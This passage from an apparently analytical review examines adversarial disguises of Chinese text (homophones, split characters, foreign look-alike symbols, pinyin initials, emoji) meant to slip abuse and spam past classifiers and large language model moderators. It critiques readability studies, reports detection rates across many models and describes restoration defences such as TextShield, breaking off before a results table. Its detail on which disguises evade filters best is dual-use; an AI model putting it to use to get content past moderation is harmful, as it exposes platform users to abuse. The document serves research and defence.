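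Many of Argot's substitutions should be easier to read than either kind of wrong character in this experiment. For example, 狠 both looks and sounds like 很, whereas the Tianjin researchers deliberately chose substitutes that only looked or only sounded like the original.

In the same experiment, ten other people saw only the beginning of each sentence and guessed the next word correctly 2.2% of the time, so the students can't have relied on the preceding words alone. They probably used the intact second character, 链 ("chain"), and the rest of the sentence to recover the damaged word. An attack that alters both characters of a word, or several words in a row, removes these clues. The Tianjin sentences had one wrong character in about 20, or 5%, so the 98% figure cannot simply be applied to more heavily altered texts.

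### How people read swapped characters

Readers often recognise a word even when its characters are in the wrong order. *Functional Anatomy of Recognition of Chinese Multi-Character Words* describes an experiment by Taft, Zhu and Peng in which people decided whether strings of characters were real words. They took longer to reject reversed words than other meaningless strings, which suggests they tended to see the real word. They might, for example, take 演表 for 表演 ("performance").

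In *Character Decomposition and Transposition Processes of Chinese Compound Words*, Cao, Yang and Yan (2017) showed readers a rapid stream of characters, each for only 30 milliseconds. Readers could still identify two-character words with their characters reversed, but not as well as words in normal order.

A swap can produce another real word, as when 海上 ("at sea") becomes 上海 ("Shanghai"), but this is rare. *Native and Non-Native Speakers' Recognition of Chinese Two-Character Words* gives a 96.7% chance that reversing a two-character word produces a non-word. About 800 common words are exceptions, including 领带 ("tie"), which becomes 带领 ("to lead"). Even with such words, readers do not seem to register the order immediately. In an experiment described in the same paper, briefly seeing 带领 affected people's response to 西装 ("suit") as much as briefly seeing 领带 did.

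These experiments reversed the characters within a single word. The swaps in CNTP, the dataset of disguised abusive sentences, can also cross word boundaries. In one published example, the last character of one word swaps with the first character of the next, which breaks up both words. This is probably harder to read. In English, jumbled words are especially difficult when the first or last letter moves, according to *Dual-route processing of horizontally and vertically jumbled Chinese words*.

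### Argot's volunteers

Liu and colleagues tested whether people could read Argot's texts by recruiting 25 native speakers aged about 24. For each of 50 randomly selected texts, the volunteers saw the original and altered versions together. They judged whether the altered text was comprehensible, chose a label for it, and rated how good its meaning was compared with the original's, from 0 to 5. They found 84% of the altered texts readable, chose the original label 91% of the time, and rated the meaning 4.6 on average.

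The paper describes the first two figures as shares of volunteers, but 91% of 25 people is not a whole number. The figures are more likely shares of all the answers, which would total 1,250 if every volunteer judged every text.

The main weakness of this test is that the volunteers could see the originals. Someone who has just read 早餐好吃 ("the breakfast is tasty") will recognise 早餐号吃 at once, but a person reading the altered review on a website won't have seen the original. The volunteers could also copy the label from the original without understanding the altered text.

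The results suggest that the originals did influence the answers. The volunteers gave the right label more often than they found the text readable, so in at least 7% of cases they correctly labelled a text that they considered unreadable. The quality scores are also surprisingly high. Even if every readable text had received the full 5 points, the unreadable ones must have averaged about 2.5 to produce the overall score:

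0.84 × 5 + 0.16 × 2.5 = 4.6

If the readable texts scored lower, the unreadable ones must have scored even higher. It is odd for a rater to give half marks or more for meaning to a text they can't understand, unless they know from the original what it is supposed to mean. Some of the correct labels may also have been guesses, since a review could only be labelled positive or negative.

Liu and colleagues do not specify which classifiers the 50 texts were meant to fool, but they present the test alongside their attacks on CNN and LSTM classifiers. They report no separate reading test for the far more heavily altered texts that fooled BERT and similar models, although they acknowledge that more changes tend to make a text harder to read. The 84% therefore does not show that Argot can fool BERT with readable texts.

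### Ratings by type of change

Yang and colleagues had four native speakers check the sentences in CNTP. Two had a bachelor's degree in literature and two a master's degree in engineering. They rated readability from 1 ("completely unreadable") to 5 ("fully readable and coherent"), and the researchers discarded sentences that scored below 3. The average scores were:

| Change | Readability | Perturbation rate |
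|---|---|---|
| Traditional characters | 4.5 | 27% |
| Full pinyin | 4.4 | 29% |
| Homophones | 4.2 | 28% |
| Emoji | 3.9 | 29% |
| Swapped order | 3.8 | 27% |
| Similar glyphs | 3.7 | 29% |
| Split characters | 3.5 | 27% |
| Pinyin initials | 3.5 | 28% |

Discarding the worst sentences probably raised the average only slightly. Yang and colleagues started with 2,533 abusive sentences, so eight versions of each would make 20,264. The finished dataset contains 20,087, so they removed at most 177, or less than 1%, unless they replaced some of the rejected sentences. However, a sentence could stay in the dataset with a score of 3, the midpoint of the scale. If no split sentence scored below 3 and the average was 3.5, at least half of them must have scored below 4.

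Homophones scored higher than similar glyphs in the CNTP ratings but disrupted reading more in the Tianjin experiment. These results are compatible because the ratings did not measure time, and a homophone can slow a reader at first but still be easy to work out by saying the sentence aloud. The ease of working out words from their sound would also explain the high score for full pinyin. The letters show straight away that the sound matters, while a homophone first suggests a wrong meaning. Pinyin initials leave out most of the sound, so the reader has to guess the rest.

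The annotators may also have found the disguised texts easier to read than ordinary readers would. They checked whether a language model had correctly marked the abusive words in the original sentences, so they may already have known the wording when they rated the disguised versions. Anyone who rated several versions of a sentence could have used an easy one, such as the version in traditional characters, to understand a harder one.

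### Natural wording is not the same as clear meaning

Kang and colleagues instead had three annotators with a background in Chinese linguistics rate the output of CITA, their generator of hostile comments. The annotators scored it from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, indirectness, naturalness and how likely it seemed to get past a filter. Naturalness meant being fluent, coherent and plausible as a social media comment.

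The average for naturalness rose from 3.95 to 4.20 when CITA made its replies more indirect, then fell to 3.59 when it disguised the characters. The annotators agreed well on naturalness, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.813, where 1 is perfect agreement. Disguising the characters made the text look less like ordinary Chinese, but the score doesn't show how many people would misunderstand it. For example, a sentence that mixes simplified and traditional characters looks odd but is still clear to someone who reads both.

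An altered text can also read naturally but hide the original meaning. In one example from Kang and colleagues, the homophone rewriter changed 女学生 (nǚ xuéshēng, "female student") to 吕学生 (Lǚ xuéshēng), which reads as "the student named Lü". The new phrase is natural Chinese, so a reader has little reason to suspect that it stands for something else. But a reader who takes it literally will miss that the sentence was about the treatment of women.

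The harmfulness ratings come closer to a test of understanding, because a reader who misses the message should not find it hostile. These ratings fell only slightly when the comments were disguised, from 4.15 to 3.97. However, the annotators could consult the discussion each comment replied to. Kang and colleagues also do not report separate ratings for the four kinds of disguise, so a good result for traditional characters could hide a poor one for homophones or swaps.

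### Recovering characters without context

The *SinoGlyphBench* test is stricter in one respect, because readers had to produce the original character themselves. Wang and colleagues showed two undergraduates 572 disguised characters without surrounding text. Some were split into components, and others contained look-alike symbols from other scripts. The students made ten mistakes in 1,144 answers (99.13% correct), and they never both missed the same character.

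Only about 5% of these characters contained foreign symbols. Wang and colleagues do not give the number, but it can be calculated from their percentages. The students recovered 100% of the characters with foreign symbols and 99.08% of the split ones, so all ten mistakes were on split characters. Ten mistakes are 0.92% of about 1,087 answers, which corresponds to roughly 543 split characters. Allowing for rounding, this leaves 26 to 31 characters with foreign symbols.

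A perfect score on so few characters is weak evidence. Yet half of the benchmark's evaluations used foreign symbols, the changes that language models handled worst when they received the text as codes. People were therefore tested least on the changes with the largest reported gap between people and models.

In a second test, two undergraduates compared 200 pairs of sentences, one version with split characters and one with foreign symbols. Wang and colleagues counted 148 preferences for foreign symbols, 20 for split characters and 32 cases without a clear result. They counted a preference if at least one student expressed it and the other did not choose the opposite. Agreement between the students was moderate, with a kappa of 0.414. The result suggests that foreign symbols do not look worse to readers than split characters, but a preference does not show that a reader understood the sentence.

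Recognising a single character is also different from reading a sentence. The students had no context, which made the task harder. But they could see where each disguised character began and ended, and Wang and colleagues had already removed any substitution that they themselves could not recognise. In running text, a reader must first notice that two characters belong together. 女子 can be the split form of 好 ("good"), but it is also an ordinary word for "woman". A test of isolated characters can't measure how often this ambiguity misleads people.

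### Why the perturbation rate is a weak substitute

In the CNTP ratings, the perturbation rate can be a poor guide to readability. Traditional characters and split characters both had a rate of 27%, but their readability scores differed by one point on a five-point scale. Full pinyin had a slightly higher rate than splitting but was much easier to read.

The rate can be misleading even when the kind of change stays the same. Take the hotel review from the search example, 酒店干净，早餐好吃 ("The hotel is clean and the breakfast is tasty"). Both of the following versions replace two of its eight characters with homophones, ignoring tone:

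- 酒店干静，早餐号吃
- 酒店干净，枣参好吃

In the first version, each altered word keeps one correct character, and neither 干静 nor 号吃 makes sense, so the reader looks for another meaning. In the second, both characters of 早餐 (zǎocān, "breakfast") have changed. 枣 means "jujube", a kind of date, and 参, which can be pronounced cān, is also the character for ginseng, so a reader could conclude that the hotel serves tasty jujubes and ginseng. Both versions have a perturbation rate of 25%.

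Each altered character is harder to correct when others around it are altered too. If one character in 20 is wrong, the reader can use almost the whole sentence to correct it, but if a third are wrong, the reader has to rely on characters that may also be wrong. Doubling the share of wrong characters could therefore more than double the difficulty of reading the text.

Most papers give only an average rate of altered characters. An average of 14% could mean that every text has about 14% of its characters altered, or that most have 5% altered and a few have 50%. Those few might be unreadable, but readers of the paper couldn't tell this from the average.

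The rate is still useful for comparing two attacks that make the same kinds of changes to the same texts, but it can't establish that people understand the altered versions.

### What a sound reading test needs

Each reader should see only one version of a text, either the original or an altered one. The Tianjin experiment is a good model, because its researchers divided the versions among the readers, mixed in other sentences and did not tell readers about the errors. They kept quiet about the errors because other researchers have suggested that people read differently when they expect mistakes. Some readers should get unaltered texts for comparison. If people give the expected label to only 95% of the originals, a result of 91% for the altered versions is a drop of four percentage points, not nine.

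Readers should then write down what they think the text says. A readability rating would not reveal the problem with the jujubes and ginseng, because a reader could misunderstand that review and still find it clear. Asking only for a sentiment label would miss it too, since the review remains positive. Judges who do not know which attack produced a text could compare the readers' answers with the original meaning.

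The test should also record how long people take. Someone may be willing to spend half a minute working out a friend's message but will probably scroll past an advertisement that takes as long. None of the four tests of Argot, CNTP, CITA and *SinoGlyphBench* reports reading times, so a text that people understand at once counts the same as one they have to work out slowly.

The choice of readers also matters. Argot's volunteers were about 24 years old, the *SinoGlyphBench* annotators were undergraduates, and the CNTP and CITA annotators had university degrees or training in linguistics. Older people may be less familiar with emoji and pinyin initials, and readers in Taiwan usually learn a different phonetic notation at school. Children may also respond differently to swapped characters, which *Exploring the Character Transposition Effect and Locus in Chinese Word Recognition* examines in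 primary school pupils. Two or three annotators cannot represent such a varied public.

Researchers could count an attack as successful only if the classifier changed its label and readers recovered the meaning. Argot's black-box attacks on the CNN and LSTM review classifiers succeeded 97.7% of the time on average. If 84% of those texts were readable, about 82% of attacks would meet both conditions, and the share could be lower for readers who had not seen the originals.

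## How commercial services and large language models perform

### Argot against Baidu's moderation service

Liu and colleagues, who developed Argot, ran most of their attacks on classifiers they had trained themselves, but they also tested one commercial filter, Baidu's online moderation service. Argot produced 300 altered messages from real spam text messages, and 30% of them (about 90) passed the filter.

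Argot did not query Baidu's service while making these messages, so this was a test of transfer. An attacker who used the service's responses to choose the changes would probably have got more messages through. Liu and colleagues concede that 30% is not a high rate but argue that it matters because spammers in China send about 40 million text messages a day.

The result is hard to interpret because the paper does not state how many of the original messages the service caught. It shows only one original, which the service blocked. If the service had let 10% of the originals through, the alterations would have raised that share by 20 percentage points, not 30. When Kang and colleagues tested CITA in 2026, Baidu's service missed more than 80% of the unaltered hostile comments from public datasets, though it may be much better at detecting spam.

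Liu and colleagues also report no separate reading test for the spam messages. Baidu has presumably changed the service since their paper appeared in 2022, so the 30% figure does not describe the filter in use today.

### Homophones and emoji in 2024

*ToxiCloakCN* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of large language models on disguised Chinese abuse. The researchers took 4,582 comments, half of them offensive, from a labelled collection of posts on Chinese discussion sites. One program replaced about 30% of the characters in each comment with homophones, and another replaced words with emoji. The researchers tested GPT-4o and three smaller models that they had first trained on a different set of offensive comments.

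They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are offensive) and recall (the share of offensive texts that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The macro F1 score is the average of two such scores, one for offensive texts and one for acceptable texts. On this dataset, random guessing would score about 0.5. These are the results with instructions in Chinese:

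| Model | Unaltered | Emoji | Homophones | Homophones, with pinyin added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.754 | 0.727 | 0.741 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.649 | 0.666 | 0.638 |
| Qwen1.5 MoE | 0.700 | 0.640 | 0.669 | 0.649 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.691 | 0.649 | 0.669 | 0.651 |

Both disguises lowered every score, but only by two to seven points. GPT-4o remained the best model, although homophones affected it more than the others. The language of the instructions also mattered. With English instructions, emoji lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.764 to 0.621.

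The last column shows the results when pinyin was added to the text. Since homophones share their pinyin, this should make the intended word easier to find. Xiao and colleagues conclude that it made every model worse. In their figures, the three smaller models did get worse, but GPT-4o improved slightly, from 0.727 to 0.741. Adding pinyin also lowered GPT-4o's score on unaltered comments from 0.796 to 0.763, so a filter that added it to every comment would lose more on ordinary text than it gained on disguised text.

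Xiao and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's explanations of a few disguised comments with those of two human annotators. In some cases, GPT-4o correctly labelled a comment as offensive but explained its meaning incorrectly, so a correct label does not prove that a model has recovered the message.

### Detection rates for eight types of change

Yang and colleagues used CNTP, their dataset of abusive sentences disguised in eight ways, to test three OpenAI models and six Chinese ones. They measured the detection rate, which is the share of abusive sentences that a model flags. The following table shows the average for the nine models, calculated from the published rates, and the range from the worst model to the best, again with Chinese instructions:

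| Change | Average detection rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 72.5–91.8% |
| Traditional characters | 89.7% | 81.3–94.9% |
| Full pinyin | 79.4% | 60.0–94.0% |
| Swapped order | 77.5% | 63.8–89.9% |
| Emoji | 73.6% | 58.4–90.2% |
| Split characters | 69.4% | 56.0–83.0% |
| Similar glyphs | 69.3% | 59.6–85.9% |
| Pinyin initials | 56.5% | 41.7–79.1% |
| Homophones | 51.3% | 39.0–68.1% |

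Homophones were the most effective disguise against every model except Qwen2.5-7B, which did slightly worse on pinyin initials. Homophones also showed the largest gap between models and people, because pinyin initials were nearly as hard for the models but much harder for human annotators to read.

Traditional characters instead increased abuse detection in seven of the nine models, with GPT-4o's rate rising from 81.3% to 93.7%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the change makes models more sensitive to harmful content, but an unusual mixture of characters may make a model more likely to flag any sentence. Testing this would require disguised versions of harmless sentences, which CNTP does not contain. On harmless sentences in ordinary writing, the false positive rate was 2.2% for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.7% for GPT-4o-mini.

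Models developed in China had no clear advantage. The three models with the highest average scores over the eight types were Chinese (Qwen-turbo at 85.6%, Yi-1.5-9B at 78.9% and GLM-4-Air at 73.7%), but so were the two with the lowest, both from DeepSeek, at about 60%. The OpenAI models scored between 67% and 73%.

The instructions mattered as much as the model. Switching from Chinese to English instructions lowered the average detection rate for disguised sentences from 70.8% to 58.3%, and GPT-4o's rate from 72.6% to 44.3%. Yang and colleagues also tried a shorter and a longer version of the Chinese instructions on three models. With the short version, Qwen-turbo went from best of the three to worst on every type of change, and its detection rate for homophones fell from 68.1% to 26.0%.

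The researchers take these lower rates as support for their original instructions. However, the higher rates may partly come from a general tendency to flag more text, and the comparison does not include false positives. A ranking of models based on one set of instructions may therefore not hold for a filter that uses another.

### Disguises by real users

Programs created the disguises in both of these datasets, and people may be more inventive. For *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) therefore collected 500 real comments from Xiaohongshu (RedNote), a Chinese social media platform. In every comment, the writer had replaced a word with characters, letters or digits that sound similar. Half of the comments are offensive, and the other half are harmless jokes or typing errors. In the harmless half, for example, 我不李姐 (wǒ bù lǐ jiě, literally "I not sister Li") stands for 我不理解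 ("I don't understand"), and 88 (bābā) stands for "bye-bye". These comments test whether a model mistakes wordplay itself for abuse.

| Model | Offensive comments caught | Acceptable comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.2% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 52.4% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.8% | 15.2% |
| o3-mini | 54.4% | 7.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 57.2% | 13.6% |

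No model caught more than 59% of the offensive comments. The models that caught the most also tended to flag more of the acceptable ones. GPT-4o was the most cautious about flagging comments, missing more than half of the offensive ones but flagging only six of the 250 acceptable ones.

Guo and colleagues argue that artificial disguises are too simple and predictable to represent real ones. GPT-4o did only slightly worse on the real comments, with a macro F1 score of 0.68, calculated from the published error counts, compared with 0.73 for the homophones in *ToxiCloakCN*. It had caught 49.0% of the homophone sentences in CNTP. The artificial tests therefore gave a roughly accurate indication of this model's performance, although the comments also differed in subject and source.

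The real comments may be harder to detect than those a filter normally receives. They were publicly visible when the researchers collected them, so RedNote's own filter had presumably let them through. There are also no undisguised versions of the comments, so it is unclear how many a model would have missed even without the disguise.

Asking models to reason step by step before answering made all five models tested this way catch fewer offensive comments. GPT-4o's share fell from 43.6% to 37.2%. In its written steps for one offensive comment, GPT-4o checked for hidden homophones, found none, and accepted the literal meaning, a remark about a building sheltered from the wind. The larger Qwen models caught fewer offensive comments partly because they flagged fewer comments of any kind. The share Qwen2.5-72B flagged fell from 58.8% to 47.2% for offensive comments and from 15.2% to 6.0% for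 harmless ones.

Adding pinyin helped GPT-4o catch 50.0% of the offensive comments, up from 43.6%, and Qwen2.5-32B catch 58.0%, up from 52.4%. Each model flagged only two or three more harmless comments. Guo and colleagues present this as a correction of the finding in *ToxiCloakCN*, but GPT-4o had also improved slightly on homophones in that study. The two studies mainly disagree about smaller models. Because every comment in the RedNote collection contains a substitution, the test can't show whether pinyin makes a model worse on ordinary text, as it did for GPT-4o in the earlier study.

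### A test with matched texts

In *SinoGlyphBench*, published in 2026, Wang and colleagues gave each model the same text with and without a disguise. They tested twelve models from six developers:

- GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini
- Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5
- DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash
- Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3-VL-32B
- Intern-S1-Pro and Intern-S2 Preview

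The disguises are split characters and look-alike symbols from other scripts. A paired evaluation compares a model's answers to the original and disguised versions of a text, with the same instructions, form of input and font. Both versions have the same content, so neither the difficulty of the subject nor disagreement about what counts as abuse can explain a change in the answer. Combining the texts, models, disguises and other settings produced 176,916 paired evaluations.

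The benchmark also separates the words that decide a text's label from the words around them. For example, the correct label for 可别给我带上，我不讨厌东北人 ("Don't lump me in with that, I don't dislike people from the Northeast") is benign, and the decisive words are 不讨厌东北人 ("don't dislike people from the Northeast"). For each disguise, Wang and colleagues made three altered versions of each text, one changing only the decisive words, one changing only the surrounding words, and one changing both.

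This comparison would be unfair if one part of a text had many more changeable characters than the other. The researchers therefore limited the difference in all 980 texts and also selected 157 texts in which both parts have the same number.

### What the disguises changed

The disguises raised the false negative rate by 6.1 percentage points and the false positive rate by 4.7 points. Models kept 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the original texts, with a plausible range of 71.0% to 81.9% after allowing for the small number of models.

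The models lost almost a quarter of their correct decisions, but accuracy fell by only 5.0 points because the disguises also turned some wrong answers into right ones. The models chose the correct label for about 50% of the originals and 45% of the disguised texts, as calculated from the results for each label. Their answers changed from right to wrong on about 12% of all pairs and from wrong to right on about 7%. Some of these changes may be ordinary instability, since a language model can also change its answer after a trivial change to its input.

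The models' accuracy on the originals was low, at about 50% (65% on the stricter set of 157 texts), partly because they had to choose among four labels. If a model labels a hostile text as abusive, the answer counts as wrong, but a filter would still block the text. The labels are also uncertain, since the annotators at first agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.333). Comparing matched texts reduces the effect of disputed labels but cannot remove it, because a change from "correct" to "incorrect" means little if the label is wrong.

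Wang and colleagues report only the changes in the false negative and false positive rates, not the rates themselves, so their results show that disguises make these models worse but not what share of harmful texts would get past them. Some of the original texts came from CNTP and the RedNote collection and already contained a disguise, so the originals were not all ordinary Chinese.

The disguises increased both false negatives and false positives. False negatives rose by 5.6 points for hostile texts and 7.5 for abusive ones. Accuracy on benign texts fell from 89.4% to 78.3%, but only about half of this fall came from models labelling them harmful. Nearly all the rest came from models labelling them "context-dependent", meaning too vague to settle, which the benchmark does not count as a false positive. If an operator sent texts with this label to human moderators, the moderators would have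 more to check.

### Decisive words and their surroundings

The location of the changes made a difference:

| Altered part | Fall in accuracy (points) | Rise in false positives (points) | Correct decisions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive words | 4.4 | 5.1 | 77.3% |
| Surroundings | 2.1 | 4.8 | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 | about 4 | 68.3% |

Changing the decisive words lowered accuracy by 2.0 points more than changing the surrounding text. Differences in the number of changes explain little of this gap, which was still 1.8 points after the researchers adjusted for them.

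However, models also lost 18.4% of their correct decisions when only the surrounding text had changed, compared with 22.7% when only the decisive words had changed. False positives rose by nearly the same amount in both cases. A filter that repaired only the suspicious words would therefore probably still make some of these errors.

Altering both parts hid harmful texts especially well, raising the false negative rate by 12.5 points, compared with an average of about 3 points for altering only one part. That increase is about four times as large, more than the doubling that the larger number of changes would explain. A likely reason is that intact words help a model work out the damaged ones, as they do for human readers.

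### Text and image input

Ten of the models can also take the text as a picture, and Wang and colleagues tested these with clean black characters on a white background. Pictures helped with one disguise and made the other harder. On the stricter set, these ten models kept 76.1% of their correct decisions when they received foreign symbols as text, but 80.7% when they received them as a picture. For split characters, the figure fell from 82.6% to 78.1%. (The averages for text are calculated from the published results for each model.)

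This fits the earlier explanation that foreign symbols mislead models mainly through their codes, since a picture should then remove much of the difficulty. Split characters are valid Chinese characters whether the model receives them as text or as a picture. A picture adds the risk of misreading them, and the model must still recognize that two characters belong together.

The models themselves differed far more than the two forms of input. The following table shows the share of correct decisions that each model kept when both the decisive words and their surroundings were disguised:

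| Model | Split, as text | Foreign symbols, as text | Split, as picture | Foreign symbols, as picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.1% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.2% | 85.4% | 93.1% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.2% | 76.9% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.6% | 66.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.5% | 63.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 66.7% | 71.2% | 76.1% |
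| Intern-S2 Preview | 82.0% | 66.3% | 67.7% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.2% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.1% | 68.8% | 69.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.6% | 60.6% | 50.5% | 59.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 62.8% | 55.9% | 72.8% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9% | 43.3% | 57.6% | 52.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more than 90% of its correct decisions in every column, so these disguises do not defeat all language models. But it was slightly less accurate than GPT-5.5 on the original texts. When given them as text, it labelled 67.2% correctly, compared with 71.0% for GPT-5.5. Each percentage rests on roughly 80 to 115 decisions, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

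Larger models were not always more stable. According to their published descriptions, Intern-S1-Pro has about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, and Intern-S2 Preview has 35 billion. The smaller model did better in every column.

### Warning the model

The simplest countermeasure is to tell the model that a text may be disguised. With this warning, the share of correct decisions that the models kept rose by an average of only 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points. For text input, this share rose from 83.6% to 84.6% with split characters and from 76.2% to 77.6% with foreign symbols.

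The warning helped some models much more than others. When both parts of the text contained foreign symbols, it raised GPT-5.5's share from 66.7% to 76.8%. When both parts contained split characters, Qwen3-VL-32B's share fell from 68.1% to 63.9% with the warning. Operators would therefore have to test a warning on the model they use.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding examples of disguised characters to the instructions for the two Intern models. With text input and both parts disguised, the examples helped, but less than the warning alone:

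| Instructions | Split characters | Foreign symbols |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 67.0% | 54.8% |
| Warning | 78.0% | 63.0% |
| Warning with examples | 72.4% | 60.0% |

Changing the font in the pictures had no consistent effect on these two models. A serif font, which has small strokes at the ends of a character's lines, improved some results by several points and lowered others by as many as 13.

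### Reading, recovery and judgement

Wang and colleagues used the models' structured answers to find the first point at which each response went wrong: copying the visible text, recovering the original message or choosing the label. The checks for copying and recovery allowed small differences. The responses to disguised texts fell into these groups:

| First error | Share of responses |
|---|---|
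| Unusable answer | 0.1% |
| Reading the visible text | 24.8% |
| Recovering the message | 12.0% |
| Choosing the label | 32.8% |
| No error | 30.4% |

The share of each type of error depends on how much difference the checks allow. When the researchers varied these limits, reading errors ranged from 16.7% to 33.8% and labelling errors from 26.5% to 38.9%. Errors occurred at all three stages under every limit they used.

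A model can make a reading error even when it decodes the disguised text correctly. Suppose a review contains 早餐女子吃, a disguised version of 早餐好吃 ("the breakfast is tasty"), and the model returns 早餐好吃 as the visible text. This counts as a reading error because the instructions required an exact copy.

The disguises do not cause all of the labelling errors. The models also mislabelled about half of the original texts, and Wang and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for those. Many of the labelling errors may therefore come from the same disagreements about what counts as hostile or abusive that lowered accuracy on the originals.

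Models labelled about 45% of the disguised texts correctly, but only 30.4% of responses had no error at any stage. In about a third of the correctly labelled cases, then, the model had miscopied the text or failed to recover the message. Some of these errors will be harmless copying differences, but other correct labels were probably lucky guesses or judgements based on the words left intact.

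## Defence by restoring the original text

A filter can try to turn a disguised text back into ordinary Chinese before classifying it. An operator can keep an existing classifier and add a program that restores the text first. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (2018) describes an early version for English. Its program searches each comment for misspelled forms of words on a list, replaces them with the plain spelling, and passes the result to the classifier.

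Even perfect restoration can only make a filter perform as well as it does on undisguised text, and Tencent's and Baidu's filters already performed poorly on undisguised text in the CITA tests.

### Rules for reversing simple changes

Traditional characters are the easiest to undo. A conversion table replaces each one with its simplified form, such as 樂 with 乐 ("happy"), with few exceptions. One is 乾, which becomes 干 when it means "dry" but stays the same in the name of the emperor 乾隆 (Qianlong). In *TextShield*, Li, Du and colleagues (2020) examined disguised posts by real users and found that few relied on traditional characters, probably because platforms already convert them.

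To restore characters disguised with symbols from other scripts, a program needs a table of look-alikes. A rule could replace the Japanese letters カロ with 力口 and then join these into 加 ("add"). But カロリー is the Japanese word for "calorie", so the same rule would garble the label of an imported snack. The program could avoid this by checking the neighbouring symbols, which are also Japanese on the label but would be Chinese in a disguised sentence.

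Joining split characters is less certain. The components 日 and 月 form 明 ("bright"), but joining them in 日月潭, the name of Sun Moon Lake in Taiwan, would be a mistake. A dictionary of names would prevent that error. In other cases the components fit together in several ways. 木又寸 is a split form of 树 ("tree"), but 木 and 又 alone form 权 ("power"), while 又 and 寸 form 对 ("correct"). A program that joins the first pair it finds will produce the meaningless 权寸.

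Wang and colleagues advise against filters that skip restoration and block texts with unusual characters, because people also use mixed scripts, dialect spellings and creative typography for harmless purposes.

### One sound, several words

A lookup table cannot reverse homophone substitution, because each character has too many possible originals. Only the context can show which one the writer meant. In *Breaking the Cloak!*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025) linked 3,613 characters from one dataset by sound, ignoring tone and allowing for regional accents. This produced 141,683 links, an average of at least 39 per character.

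Take the restaurant review 这个汤很先, literally "This soup is very first". The last character, 先 (xiān), makes no sense here, so a program tries others with the same pinyin:

- 这个汤很鲜 (xiān): "This soup is delicious."
- 这个汤很咸 (xián): "This soup is very salty."
- 这个汤很险 (xiǎn): "This soup is very dangerous."
- 这个汤很县 (xiàn): "This soup is very county."

A language model can rule out the last two as improbable. The first two are ordinary sentences, but one is praise and the other a complaint. The substitute's tone favours 鲜, although writers often ignore tone when they choose a substitute. If the review continues with 我喝了三杯水 ("I drank three glasses of water"), 咸 is more likely. Without such a clue, the program has to guess, and a sentiment classifier then processes the guess as if the reviewer had written it.

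Some wrong guesses at the original text do no harm. *Chinese Spelling Correction*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), discusses the sentence 服务生说咬30元, "The waiter said bite 30 yuan". The source dataset accepts only 要 ("ask for") as the correction of 咬 ("bite"), but 收 ("charge") fits equally well. A test that requires the exact original would count 收 as an error even though the meaning is the same.

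### How TextShield works

TextShield combines restoration with a classifier that tolerates some remaining errors. Its first two authors also led the 2021 study of user comments that passed the filters of Baidu and NetEase. Their example is the slogan 洁身自好，远离赌博 ("Keep your nose clean, keep away from gambling"), in which an attacker has changed 赌博 ("gambling") to 堵搏, two characters that look and sound like the originals.

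The altered slogan first goes through a translation model of the kind used between languages, except that it translates disguised Chinese into ordinary Chinese. One part of the model, the encoder, converts the input into vectors. Another part, the decoder, writes the output one character at a time. For an altered text x and a possible output z, the model calculates

p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) × p(z₂ | z₁, x) × p(z₃ | z₁, z₂, x) × …

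Each factor is the probability of the next character, given the input and the characters already written. The decoder copies 洁身自好远离 unchanged. 赌 ("gamble") is much more likely than 堵 ("block") to follow 远离 ("keep away from"), and the model has learned from its training pairs that 堵 can stand for 赌, so it writes 赌, then 博. The model uses beam search, so one poor early choice does not determine the result.

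The second stage matters when the translation is incomplete. Suppose it repairs 搏 but leaves 堵, giving 堵博. TextShield represents each character with three vectors:

- **Meaning:** a word2vec vector, which for 堵 probably has more to do with traffic than with gambling.
- **Shape:** a vector that a small image-recognition network produces from a picture of 24 by 24 pixels. The pictures of 堵 and 赌 share the component 者.
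- **Sound:** a vector for the character's pinyin. It is the same for both characters, since both are pronounced dǔ.

The final stage combines these vectors and calculates a confidence for each label. Li and colleagues tried joining the vectors before classification, and also tried processing each kind of vector in its own network and then joining the results. Neither method was consistently better.

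In one example, a classifier without the defence labelled a disguised insulting comment normal with 71.3% confidence. After the translation model repaired all but one of the changes, the comment was labelled toxic with 74.2% confidence. Adding information about the characters' shape and sound raised this to 98.2%, almost the same as for the undisguised comment.

### TextShield's results

Li and colleagues collected comments from Weibo, Taobao and other platforms and built one dataset for abuse and one for pornography, each with 10,000 harmful and 10,000 acceptable texts. The texts averaged about 40 characters. To train the translation model, they generated two million pairs of altered and original sentences for each task, half from film reviews and half from the harmful-content datasets.

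They then attacked the classifiers with a Chinese version of *TextBugger*. It could insert symbols, split characters, or replace them with pinyin, traditional forms, look-alikes or homophones, but could alter at most four words per text. The attacker could query the whole system, including the translation model, and adapt to its outputs. The researchers separately collected 2,000 abusive texts that real users had disguised.

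The table below shows results for abuse detection with a CNN. Attack success is the share of correctly labelled texts that the attack caused the system to mislabel. The column for users' disguises covers texts with up to three changes.

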